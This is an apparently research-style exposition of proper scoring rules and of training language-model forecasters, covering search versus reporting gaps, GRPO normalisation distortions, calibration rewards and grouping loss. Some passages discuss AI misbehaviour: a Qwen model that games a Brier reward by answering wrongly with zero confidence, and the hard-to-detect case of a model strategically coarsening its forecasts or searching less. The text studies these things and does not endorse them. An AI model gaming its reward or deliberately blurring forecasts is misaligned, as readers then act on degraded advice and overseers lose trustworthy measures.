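Capacity also affects what counts as available information. Suppose the original town's archive records the kind of day in an encrypted file. Someone with unlimited time could try every key and learn whether the chance of rain is 80% or 20%. A model that can't decrypt the file can do no better than forecast 50%. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also uses encryption to show that a text can contain information that a given reader can't use.

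Predictive V-information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures the usable part. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives the definition. Let V be the family of forecasting functions a model can compute, and let H_V(Y | X) be the best expected log score that any function in V achieves with the input X. Let H_V(Y | ∅) be the best that V achieves without the input. The usable information is

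I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

With no limits on V, this quantity is the ordinary mutual information between input and outcome. For the encrypted file, the quantity is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0 if V contains no function that breaks the code. After decryption, it is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193.

Decryption is a calculation on the file, and no calculation can add information in the ordinary sense. But *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) explains that computation can "create" information for a reader with limited computing power. The Blackwell order therefore applies differently to such readers. The decrypted file can't rank above the encrypted one, because it is a function of it, but a farmer who can't break the code would find the decrypted file more useful. Similarly, step-by-step reasoning can help a language model by allowing more computation before the answer.

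The structure that a limited forecaster misses looks random to it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) formalizes this using the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within a time limit. The length of that program measures the structure an observer with that much time can extract, and the rest of the description counts as random. An observer with more time may find structure in some of what looked random.

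*Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) connects this apparent randomness to calibration. Its proof builds a simple predictor through a limited number of small updates, stopping when the predictor passes a relaxed calibration test against a set of simple functions. The predictor's divergence from the truth then approximately equals its entropy minus the true entropy. For the encrypted file, a forecast of 50% has an entropy of 0.693 and the truth has an entropy of 0.500, so the model loses 0.193 by treating structure as randomness.

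V-information describes the best function in the family V, not the one a model actually uses. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* constructs two systems with the same one bit of usable information, one of which is always right while the other is wrong half the time. A model's excess log score therefore has two parts. The first is the gap between the truth and the best function in V, which is due to limited capacity. The second is the gap between that function and the model's own forecasts. In the three-day town, a model restricted to two forecasts loses at least 0.034. If it forecasts 10.5% and 50%, it loses a further 0.005, which could come from a stake in the farmer's decision or from training that settled on the wrong merger.

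## How do language models trained on proper scores fall short?

In the town examples, we know the true chance of rain, so we can calculate exactly what a forecaster loses and why. But nobody knows the true probability of a real election result or court ruling. Researchers who train language models on such events see only the scores, and a poor score can mean that the model missed the evidence or that it used what it read poorly.

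### Splitting the loss in two

Suppose a model can search an archive and then forecasts an event. Let q_A be the probability of the event given the whole archive, q_R the probability given what the model has read, and p the probability it reports. The loss from reporting p instead of q_A has two parts:

loss(p) − loss(q_A) = [loss(q_R) − loss(q_A)] + [loss(p) − loss(q_R)].

Given the whole archive, the event has probability q_A, so the first bracket averages out to the divergence D(q_A, q_R). Given only what the model has read, the event has probability q_R, so the second bracket averages out to D(q_R, p). Ye and colleagues use this argument to prove that the expected extra loss is

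E[D(q_A, q_R)] + E[D(q_R, p)],

which is the information gap plus the reporting gap. Under a strictly proper score neither gap can be negative, and both are zero only if p = q_R = q_A. If reading is free, the best-scoring model therefore reads everything that would change its probability and then reports that probability honestly.

The proof assumes that the model learns about the outcome only from the archive. A model that had memorized the outcome from its original training text could score better than q_A, so Ye and colleagues trained only on forecasts dated after the model's release. The proof also covers only the sum of the two gaps, so training can lower the sum while widening one of them.

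### When looking has a price

Searching and reading take time and computing power. In the original town, the archive improves the expected Brier score by 0.09 a day and the poor barometer by only 0.01. If consulting either one carries a penalty of 0.02, a forecaster that weighs the penalty against the improvement will open the archive and ignore the barometer. If the penalty for the archive is 0.10, the forecaster will say 50% every day, which is an honest report of what it knows.

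The value of evidence is the average of the score's convex function G over the probabilities the forecaster might hold after seeing it, minus G at the probability held before. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (Chen and Yu, 2021) uses this quantity to compare scores. A strictly proper score makes it positive for any evidence that could change the forecast, but it can still be too small to justify the effort of getting the evidence. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) derives the same kind of cut-off for risk-averse forecasters. Multiplying a score by ten doesn't change which report is best, but it justifies ten times as much effort to get any given piece of evidence.

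Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, ask which strictly proper scores encourage the most careful forecasts. Their expert must forecast tomorrow's toss of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Today the expert can toss the coin any number of times, at a cost of c per toss. After n tosses with k heads, the expert's probability of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). One more toss improves the expected score by about p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2n²), where p is the coin's true bias and G″ is the curvature of G. The expert stops when this gain falls below c, after about

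n = √(p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2c)) tosses.

To compare scores fairly, Neyman and colleagues scale them so that an expert who knows the bias earns 1 on average and one who never tosses the coin earns 0. If a toss costs 0.0001, the formula gives about 173 tosses of a fair coin under the Brier score, but only 75 for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. Under the log score it gives about 161 tosses for either coin, because the log score curves much more sharply near 0 and 1.

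When the cost c is small, the expert's average error is proportional to the fourth root of c, so halving the error requires a stake 16 times as large. The choice of score matters much less. Neyman and colleagues' formula gives an average error about 7% lower under the log score than under the Brier score, and their best possible rule lowers it by only another 3%.

Rewarding the search for evidence can also conflict with penalizing coarse forecasts. Chen and Yu show that if the designer knows which single piece of evidence the forecaster can get, the best bounded score has a V-shaped G with its point at the starting probability. For the town, this is G(p) = |2p − 1|. Consulting the archive then raises the expected reward by 0.6, compared with 0.36 under a Brier score on the same scale. But each side of the V is straight, so the score is proper but not strictly proper. On an 80% day, the forecaster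 would expect the same reward for saying 60% or 100% as for saying 80%.

Language models that search for evidence must also choose when to stop. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of benchmark papers in which none of the eight papers on agents reported what the agents cost to run. Readers therefore can't tell whether a better score came from better judgement or more searching.

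### Teaching a model to search and report

The reward in AlphaBet, the training method of Ye and colleagues, includes no penalty for searching. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model released in July 2025, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecast each event on several dates before the event resolved, which gave 3,965 tasks. On each date it could search news published up to then, read articles and run calculations, with a limit of 200 tool calls. The reward was the negative Brier score, with deductions for badly formatted answers and invalid tool calls.

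They then tested the model on Forecast-Dojo, a set of 230 later events from the same source, and on 343 questions from another benchmark, FutureX. Most of the events had more than two possible outcomes. The scores below use Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, no forecasting training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
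| GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster training | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.624 | 0.497 |

Training also raised how often the model's top choice was right, from 41.6% to 50.5% on Forecast-Dojo and from 51.3% to 57.9% on FutureX. Using several dates helped most with early forecasts, improving the Brier score by 0.072 for those made more than two weeks ahead but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

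After training, the model's log score on Forecast-Dojo was still much worse than the Polymarket crowd's. The difference was 0.399 per forecast, down from 0.726 before training. Traders may have known things that weren't in the archive of English-language news, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the two gaps.

OpenForecaster is an earlier method that trains a model on questions with a fixed set of articles attached. On Forecast-Dojo, the trained model scored worse than the untrained one and made fewer tool calls per forecast (8.3 versus 12.4). Ye and colleagues think it probably scored worse because it gathered less evidence. The answer format may also have contributed. OpenForecaster gives one answer and a confidence, and the test spread the remaining probability evenly over the other outcomes, so the scored forecast couldn't reflect any distinctions the model could have drawn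 among them.

In one version of AlphaBet, the model kept a notebook from one date to the next, but it scored slightly worse than the version without one. The reward for each date depended only on that date's forecast, so the model got no credit for notes that helped it later.

### Swapping the evidence

To find out which gap the training had narrowed, Ye and colleagues saved the search results and articles that each agent had gathered, then asked several models that couldn't search to make forecasts from them. The value of better searching is the difference in score when the same model uses evidence from two different agents, and the value of better reporting is the difference when two models use the same evidence. The table shows Brier scores on Forecast-Dojo.

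| Reader | Untrained model's evidence | AlphaBet's evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

All four readers did better with AlphaBet's evidence, by 0.011 to 0.016. Two of them were models from other companies, so AlphaBet had learned to find articles that are useful to other models too. Its reporting improved more than its search for evidence. With the same evidence, AlphaBet beat the untrained model by about 0.06, roughly four-fifths of the total improvement from 0.702 to 0.628. AlphaBet was also better by 0.035 when neither model had any articles, so part of the gain came from better default probabilities rather than better reading.

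These are improvements in the two gaps, whose sizes remain unknown. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.016 better than AlphaBet when using AlphaBet's own evidence. AlphaBet may have left some of that evidence unused, but GPT-5.6 Terra was also ahead when neither had any evidence, and its knowledge runs to February 2026, about half a year beyond GLM-4.5-Air's release.

### How normalising rewards changes the best report

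A strictly proper reward makes the honest probability optimal only if the training procedure preserves the reward's incentives. One common procedure, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times. It then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Standard GRPO also divides each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

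Subtracting the average doesn't change the direction of the expected update, as Ye and colleagues prove, but dividing by the standard deviation can. Let σ_k be the standard deviation of the scores that the model's sampled forecasts would receive if outcome k happened. With a large group, the update pushes the model away from the true probabilities q(k) and towards

q̃(k) = [q(k)/(σ_k + ε)] / Σⱼ [q(j)/(σⱼ + ε)],

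where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The two sets of probabilities agree only if σ_k is the same for every outcome.

Suppose the true chance of rain is 80% and the model says 75% half of the time and 85% the other half. If it rains, the Brier scores are 0.0625 and 0.0225, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If it stays dry, they are 0.5625 and 0.7225, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Dividing by these standard deviations gives each wet day four times the weight it should have relative to a dry day. The new target is (0.8/0.02)/(0.8/0.02 + 0.2/0.08), or 94%. Once the model's forecasts centre on 94%, the target rises to about 98%, and it keeps rising towards 100% until the spread of the forecasts is so small that ε matters.

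A different strictly proper score wouldn't prevent this. Under any smooth one, a small change in a forecast of p has p/(1 − p) times as large an effect on a dry day's score as on a wet day's. That ratio makes honest reporting optimal, and dividing by the standard deviation removes it.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) had already shown that this division makes models overconfident about yes-or-no events, and that removing it restores calibration. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes. Ye and colleagues tested the effect by training GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, under two rewards. The table shows the results on Forecast-Dojo after 39 training steps.

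| Reward | Divided by standard deviation | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | 0.763 | 2.005 |
| Brier | no | 0.673 | 1.515 |
| Log | yes | 0.779 | 2.127 |
| Log | no | 0.687 | 1.542 |

With the division, both models had a worse Brier score than the untrained model's 0.731. Under the Brier reward, some of the increase in loss came from 121 unusable answers out of 3,188, but the differences remained significant among usable answers alone. The models' top choices were about as accurate with the division as without it. Most of the added loss came from miscalibration rather than lost resolution, so a reader with a long record of forecasts and outcomes could correct much of it by relabelling the forecasts.

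*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) gives further evidence that models follow such shifted targets, though its experiments don't use proper scores, because each answer's reward depends on the other answers in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards moved the predicted end point of training by up to 0.19, and models with 9 billion parameters finished training within 0.01 of the prediction.

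Training can't use the log score's infinite penalty for assigning 0% to an outcome that happens, and removing it causes a smaller departure from strict propriety. Ye and colleagues treat any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when scoring the outcome that happened. They point out that a model then does slightly better by reporting 0% for an event whose true probability is 0.05%. The modified score therefore rewards a model for reporting rare events as impossible, which matters if the rare event is a disaster.

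### Five scores, five forecasters

Even without the division, models trained on different strictly proper scores can turn out differently. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with each of five scores. They used 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events for training and 965 for testing. Each question came with news summaries from before the forecast date. The models couldn't search for more, so the experiment concerns only how they used the evidence they were given.

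Besides the Brier, log and spherical scores, they used two scores from the beta family. In the earlier interpretation, Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to farmers whose cover costs around 12.5% of the amount at stake, and Beta(8,8) to those whose cover costs around 50%. The starting model, data, number of training steps and other settings were the same for all five scores.

| Training score | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUC |
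|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and event frequencies after sorting the forecasts into ten bins. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so exaggerating them all in the same way doesn't change it. For comparison, the events happened in 28.5% of the test questions, and always forecasting 28.5% would give a Brier score of 0.204 and an AUC of 0.5.

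All five trained models had significantly better Brier scores than the untrained one. Four of them also had about half the calibration error or less, while AUC rose by at most 0.026. Training improved calibration more than it improved how the models ranked the questions by likelihood.

Five scores with the same best report can produce different models because a model learns from the differences between the scores of its sampled forecasts. If it forecasts 5% in one attempt and 10% in another, and the event happens, the log score of the 10% forecast is better by 0.69. If the forecasts were 50% and 55%, the difference would be only 0.10. Under the Brier score, the differences are 0.093 and 0.048. The training signal from the first pair is therefore about seven times as large as from the second under the log score, but only about twice as large under the Brier score. This wouldn't matter with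 unlimited data and a perfect optimizer, but these models had 200 training steps.

Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide each improvement into three parts. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall, information is how closely the forecasts follow what determines the outcomes, and noise is variation unrelated to the outcomes. The figures are percentages of the untrained model's Brier score, as estimated by the statistical model. A negative number means training made that part worse.

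| Training score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

The models trained on the log and Brier scores both improved by about 10% overall, but the Brier-trained model used more information and the log-trained model was more consistent. Consistency matters more to a reader who acts on a single answer, because noise partly cancels when several forecasts are combined. Taking the median of five attempts improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

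The main comparison used one training run for each score, so luck could explain some of the differences. Turtel and colleagues therefore trained the log and Brier models three times each. On average, the log-trained models had a slightly better Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and the AUC was 0.7395 for both. Runs trained on the same score differed by more than the two averages did. But the Brier-trained models still did better on information, by 2.5 percentage points, and worse on noise, by 2.3. They also did worse on bias, by 1.2.

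The other three scores have no such replication, and all the results come from one base model and one set of questions. In the main comparison, the Brier-trained model also wrote an average of 1,089 tokens (pieces of words) per answer and the log-trained model 454, so the extra information may have come from longer reasoning. The experiment still shows that training on scores with the same best report can produce different forecasters. Limited capacity can have the same effect, but this experiment can't distinguish it from unfinished training.

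### When the model also picks the answer

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced RLCR, a reward for training models to answer questions correctly and say how confident they are. It gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability s of being right, a model that reports s as its confidence earns s − s(1 − s) = s² on average. This rises with s, so the model should choose the answer most likely to be right and report its confidence honestly.

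The Brier score alone would not do this. The model can choose an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports what looks like this outcome. A small Qwen model trained with the Brier score as its reward had a calibration error below 0.01 on sets of mathematics problems, but answered fewer than 2% of them correctly. As with the newspaper's forecast of a bank run, the model gains by making the event more predictable.

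*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that RLCR, which adds a point for correctness to a proper score, needs that score to be bounded. With the log score instead of the Brier score, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so training should favor it. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier version and also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

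RLCR rewards a model for one answer and its confidence in that answer. The reward doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among other answers, so a model can be optimal under RLCR and still leave out distinctions that a reader needs. Ordinary event forecasting avoids this problem when the outcomes are fixed in advance and the model must give a probability for each.

### Would a deliberate blur show up?

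None of these studies tests for strategic coarsening. The models had no stake in a reader's decision, and nobody acted on their forecasts during training, so the results can't show that a model with a motive to mislead would stop coarsening its forecasts. They can still show that training on a strictly proper score improves forecasts on average, as the theory predicts, and that sizeable losses remain even without such a motive.

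A small blur would also be hard to detect in these data. The smallest statistically significant difference in the evidence swaps was 0.011. Even if every test question were about a yes-or-no event with a true probability of 45% or 55%, a model that always said 50% would lose only 0.005 on the same scale. Yet this blur could change the decision of anyone whose threshold lies between 45% and 55%.

The division into bias, information and noise doesn't identify a motive either. If a language model gives different cases the same forecast, this appears in the statistical analysis as a lack of information, whether or not the language model could tell the cases apart.

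A forecaster could also make its forecasts less precise by gathering less evidence instead of misreporting what it believes, which would move the loss from the reporting gap to the information gap. In the town example, it could leave the archive closed and honestly report what the barometer implies. Its score would still suffer from the missing evidence, but the loss would appear in the swap experiments as poor searching. OpenForecaster came to search less without any apparent strategic reason, so a short search is weak evidence of intent.

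### How do AI forecasters compare with skilled humans?

AI systems now roughly match top human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the summer of 2026, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). A point corresponds to assigning about 1% more probability to what happened. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in the spring of 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

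The results are similar on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human superforecasters, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of predictions for the autumn.

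The leading systems are mostly specialised and combine models with elaborate search procedures. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. A system that matches skilled humans can still miss evidence and misjudge what it reads, because the humans do too. But a reader who suspects such a system of being too vague can no longer count on finding a human expert who would do better.

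## Does refinement carry over to new kinds of question?

A model that trains on elections and interest rates may later have to forecast the effect of a new drug. Whether its training score puts any pressure on that forecast depends on how the new questions relate to the old ones. Let μ(x) be how often input x comes up in training, q(x) the true chance of the event given x, and f(x) the model's forecast. Compared with honest forecasting, the expected extra loss is

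Σₓ μ(x) D(q(x), f(x)).

Under a strictly proper score, every dishonest forecast adds to this sum, but only in proportion to μ(x). After training, the mix of inputs can change, the chance of the event given an input can change, or inputs that never occurred in training can appear.

### Three ways for the questions to change

Suppose the town's weather turns wetter, so that days with an 80% chance of rain make up nine-tenths of the year, but the chance of rain on each kind of day stays the same. A forecaster who reported the true chance on both kinds of day still does, so it stays calibrated and as refined as before. The constant 50% forecaster is no longer calibrated, because rain now falls on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of days.

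A nearly honest forecaster is also fairly safe when only the mix of inputs changes. If no input becomes more than W times as common as it was in training, the extra loss grows by at most a factor of W. For example, if W is 10, an extra loss of 0.001 in training can rise to at most 0.01 on the new mix.

A model of limited capacity has to merge some cases, and the best merger for one mix of cases can be a bad one for another. In the town with 1%, 20% and 50% days, the best two-forecast model under the Brier score merged the 1% and 20% days when all three were equally common. If 1% and 20% days each made up 48% of the year and 50% days only 4%, that model's forecasts of 10.5% and 50% would still be perfectly calibrated, but the merger would add 0.0087 to the Brier score. Merging the 20% and 50% days instead, with forecasts of 1% and about 22%, would add only 0.0033.

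Even an honest forecaster can give wrong forecasts if the chances change. Suppose the chance of rain in the original town rises from 80% to 90% on one kind of day and from 20% to 40% on the other. The old forecasts are now too low, but they still separate the two kinds of day, so anyone with a recent record of forecasts and outcomes can correct them by replacing 80% with 90% and 20% with 40%.

Refinement can also suffer. In an earlier example, half of the 80% days had an approaching storm front and the other half had sea fog, and the honest forecast was 80% for both. If the chance of rain on foggy days later falls to 40%, the same forecast covers days with two different chances of rain. Relabelling it as 60% restores calibration but leaves an extra Brier loss of 0.04 on both kinds of day. The forecaster was maximally refined in training and became coarse without changing its behaviour, because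 telling fog from a front would not have improved its training score.

Chances often change because the input leaves something out. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) adds a term to the usual decomposition for the gap between the chance given the input and the chance given the full state of the world. For example, an 80% chance of rain might average 90% in El Niño years and 70% in equally common other years. Not knowing which kind of year it is adds 0.01 to the Brier score. If every future year were an El Niño year, the 80% forecast would be ten percentage points too low.

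Forecasts for inputs that never occurred in training don't affect the expected training score, because μ(x) is zero for those inputs. Suppose it never snowed in the town during training, and two models differ only on snowy days, when one would forecast honestly and the other would always forecast 50%. Both have the same expected training score. The model's design, its earlier training and how it generalises determine which of these behaviours it learns.

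### One question in ten thousand

Some kinds of question appear in training, but only rarely. Suppose one training question in 10,000 is of a kind where the true chance is 80%, and the model forecasts 50%. This adds 0.09 to the expected Brier score on that question but only 0.000009 to the average over all questions. A model that exactly minimizes the average would still forecast 80%, because any other forecast would make the average worse. If the forecaster also has a stake in the reader's decision, rarity doesn't make it easier for that stake to outweigh the score, because the forecaster would collect the stake just as rarely.

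*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* used 7,076 training questions. If one question in 10,000 is of the rare kind, a training set that size has about a 49% chance of containing none. Even if one appears, its outcome is weak evidence. The honest 80% forecast beats 50% by 0.21 if the event happens and loses by 0.39 if it doesn't. The average advantage is 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so it takes about 28 rare questions, or about 280,000 training questions in total, for the advantage to reach two standard errors. A model needs fewer only if what it learns from common questions also applies to the rare ones.

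A developer who can recognise the rare questions can include more of them. Raising their share to one in 100 makes the average penalty a hundred times larger and leaves the best forecast unchanged, because the mix of questions doesn't affect q(x). But the developer must choose questions without looking at how they turned out, because adding only the disasters that happened would teach the model that disasters are certain.

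### Questions that resolve late or never

A forecast can be scored only against an outcome. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, the questions had horizons of 7 to 90 days, and Turtel and colleagues excluded any they couldn't resolve unambiguously. People often want advice about longer periods, such as whether a pension scheme will still be solvent in 2060. They also ask what would happen under a policy that nobody then adopts, which can never be resolved. Both kinds of question have zero weight in training.

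Scoring long-range questions as they resolve can be worse than leaving them out. Suppose each of many volcanoes has a 30% chance of erupting within 30 years. After three years, the only settled questions are about volcanoes that have erupted, so a forecast of 100% scores best. Turtel and colleagues avoid this by giving each question a fixed deadline and counting it as a "no" if the event hasn't happened by then.

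Short-range forecasts don't determine the long-range forecast, though. If a volcano has a 1% chance of erupting each year, the chance over 30 years is 26%. If the yearly chance is 1% for the first ten years, 2% for the next ten and 4% for the last ten, the 30-year chance is 51%. Two forecasters who disagree about which is right would give the same yearly forecasts and get the same scores for the first ten years.

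### Estimating grouping loss

Theory doesn't settle how much refinement carries over to new questions, so we have to measure it. One way is to look at the grouping loss, which is the loss from giving the same forecast to cases whose true probabilities differ. We can't calculate it directly because nobody knows those probabilities, but *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) shows how to estimate a lower bound without them.

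They take all the cases with about the same forecast and use half of them to train a decision tree, which sorts cases into regions where the event seems more or less common. The tree works from the output of the network's second-to-last layer, so it can use distinctions that are in the network but missing from the forecast. They then measure how often the event happens in each region among the other half. If the frequencies differ between regions, the network has given about the same forecast to cases with different chances.

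Even a useless tree will produce some differences by luck, so the estimate needs a correction. Suppose n cases share a forecast and the event happens in a fraction c of them. If region j has nⱼ cases and a frequency of mⱼ, the corrected estimate for the Brier score is

Σⱼ (nⱼ/n)(mⱼ − c)² − [Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) mⱼ(1 − mⱼ)/(nⱼ − 1) − c(1 − c)/(n − 1)].

Suppose the 60/40 forecaster said 60% on 90 days, and the tree splits them into one region of 60 days, 48 of them wet, and another of 30 days, 6 of them wet. The variance in the wet-day rate between the regions, weighted by their number of days, is 0.080. Subtracting the correction of 0.001 gives an estimate of 0.079, close to the true figure of 0.08.

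A second correction is needed because most networks give a slightly different forecast to every case. Perez-Lebel and colleagues sort the forecasts into bins. This merges cases with different forecasts, which adds grouping loss, so they subtract the added amount. The result is only a lower bound on the grouping loss, because chances may also vary within a region. A low estimate therefore doesn't show that a forecaster is refined.

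They applied the method to image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. One test used new photographs, and another used paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same objects. The "event" was that the classifier's top answer was right. They also tested BART, a language model trained to sort online questions into five topics, on questions from those topics and from five new ones.

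| Model and test | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss (at least) | Grouping loss after recalibration (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large, photographs | 84.1% | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Large, renditions | 34.8% | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| ViT L-16, photographs | 79.7% | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| ViT L-16, renditions | 27.4% | 0.096 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| BART, familiar topics | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
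| BART, new topics | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The estimated grouping loss was close to zero on familiar material and much larger on unfamiliar material. Recalibration reduced the calibration loss to 0.000 in every row but hardly changed the grouping loss. At the same level of confidence, the image classifiers tended to be right more often about sketches than about embroidery or tattoos. Accuracy may explain part of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar material, since when a classifier is nearly always right and its confidence is correspondingly high, its chance of being right can't vary much from case to case.

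Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, extended the method to language models that write their own answers. They asked LLaMA, Mistral and Mixtral models about birth dates, company founders and composers, with roughly 10,000 questions of each type. They measured a model's confidence either by the probability it stated or by how well its repeated answers agreed. Mistral-7B's confidence about birth dates looked well calibrated overall, but its calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for Indian and Chinese people. The models also tended to be more overconfident about obscure subjects than popular ones, which fits the argument about rare questions.

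Chen and colleagues recalibrated LLaMA-7B's confidence scores for its answers about composers, which were based on agreement between repeated answers. Ordinary recalibration cut the calibration loss from 0.256 to 0.002, but the estimated grouping loss rose from 0.047 to 0.088. They then used a decision tree to divide the questions into eight groups and recalibrated each group separately, which lowered the grouping loss to 0.009 and the Brier score from 0.339 to 0.271. This works because the tree groups questions by the model's internal representation of them, which contains information that the confidence scores lack. This method gave no advantage on open-ended questions such as why the sky is blue.

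A measured grouping loss also implies a minimum cost to some readers. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves a lower bound for a reader who acts above a threshold t. If the event happens in a fraction c of the cases with a given forecast, and their grouping loss under the Brier score is g, the reader loses at least

K · max(0, g − V),

where K is the amount at stake. V is (1 − c)(c − t) if c is at or above the threshold and c(t − c) if it is below.

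The constant 50% forecaster in the original town has a grouping loss of 0.09. When 100 is at stake and cover costs 50, V is zero and the bound is 9 a day, while the farmer actually loses 15. When cover costs 70, V is 0.10 and the bound is zero, although the farmer still loses 5 a day. So the bound is most informative for readers whose threshold is close to the event's frequency.

### Training in two fields and testing in a third

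The models in those experiments hadn't been trained with a proper score on the confidence they reported about new material, so the results don't show what would carry over from such training. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*. They built 96,000 training questions from three fields of biology: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. Each question gives a hypothesis and up to 16 related experimental results, and asks for the probability that a further experiment supports the hypothesis.

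Igoe and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight language model, on strictly proper scores. The most accurate version output a single number instead of text and was trained on the log score. Training on all three fields improved its average Brier score from 0.334 to 0.177, where always answering 50% would score 0.25. They then trained this version on two fields at a time and tested it on the third.

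| Test field | Fields in training | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | none | 0.363 | 0.128 | 0.015 |
| Drug effects | the other two | 0.254 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Drug effects | all three | 0.206 | 0.004 | 0.047 |
| Essential genes | none | 0.286 | 0.085 | 0.049 |
| Essential genes | the other two | 0.234 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| Essential genes | all three | 0.171 | 0.008 | 0.086 |
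| Genetic variants | none | 0.351 | 0.116 | 0.012 |
| Genetic variants | the other two | 0.299 | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Genetic variants | all three | 0.154 | 0.011 | 0.105 |

Training on the other two fields gave between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration that came from training on all three. It gave 10%, 0% and −7% of the improvement in resolution. In two of the three fields, the model that hadn't trained on the field did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

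This may be partly because the missing refinement consisted of facts about the field, which practice in the other fields would not have supplied. Before seeing any experimental results, the fully trained model gave the right answer about a genetic-variant hypothesis a probability of 73% on average. Seeing all 16 results raised that by only five percentage points.

The result may overstate how well calibration carries over to new fields. Igoe and colleagues made about half of the hypotheses true in every field, and they acknowledge that this could explain the result. A model that learns to centre its forecasts on 50% will improve in any such field. If only 10% of the hypotheses in a new field were true, and true and false ones otherwise looked the same as before, the odds implied by every forecast would be nine times too high. An 80% forecast should then be 31%, though the forecasts would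 still be in the right order.

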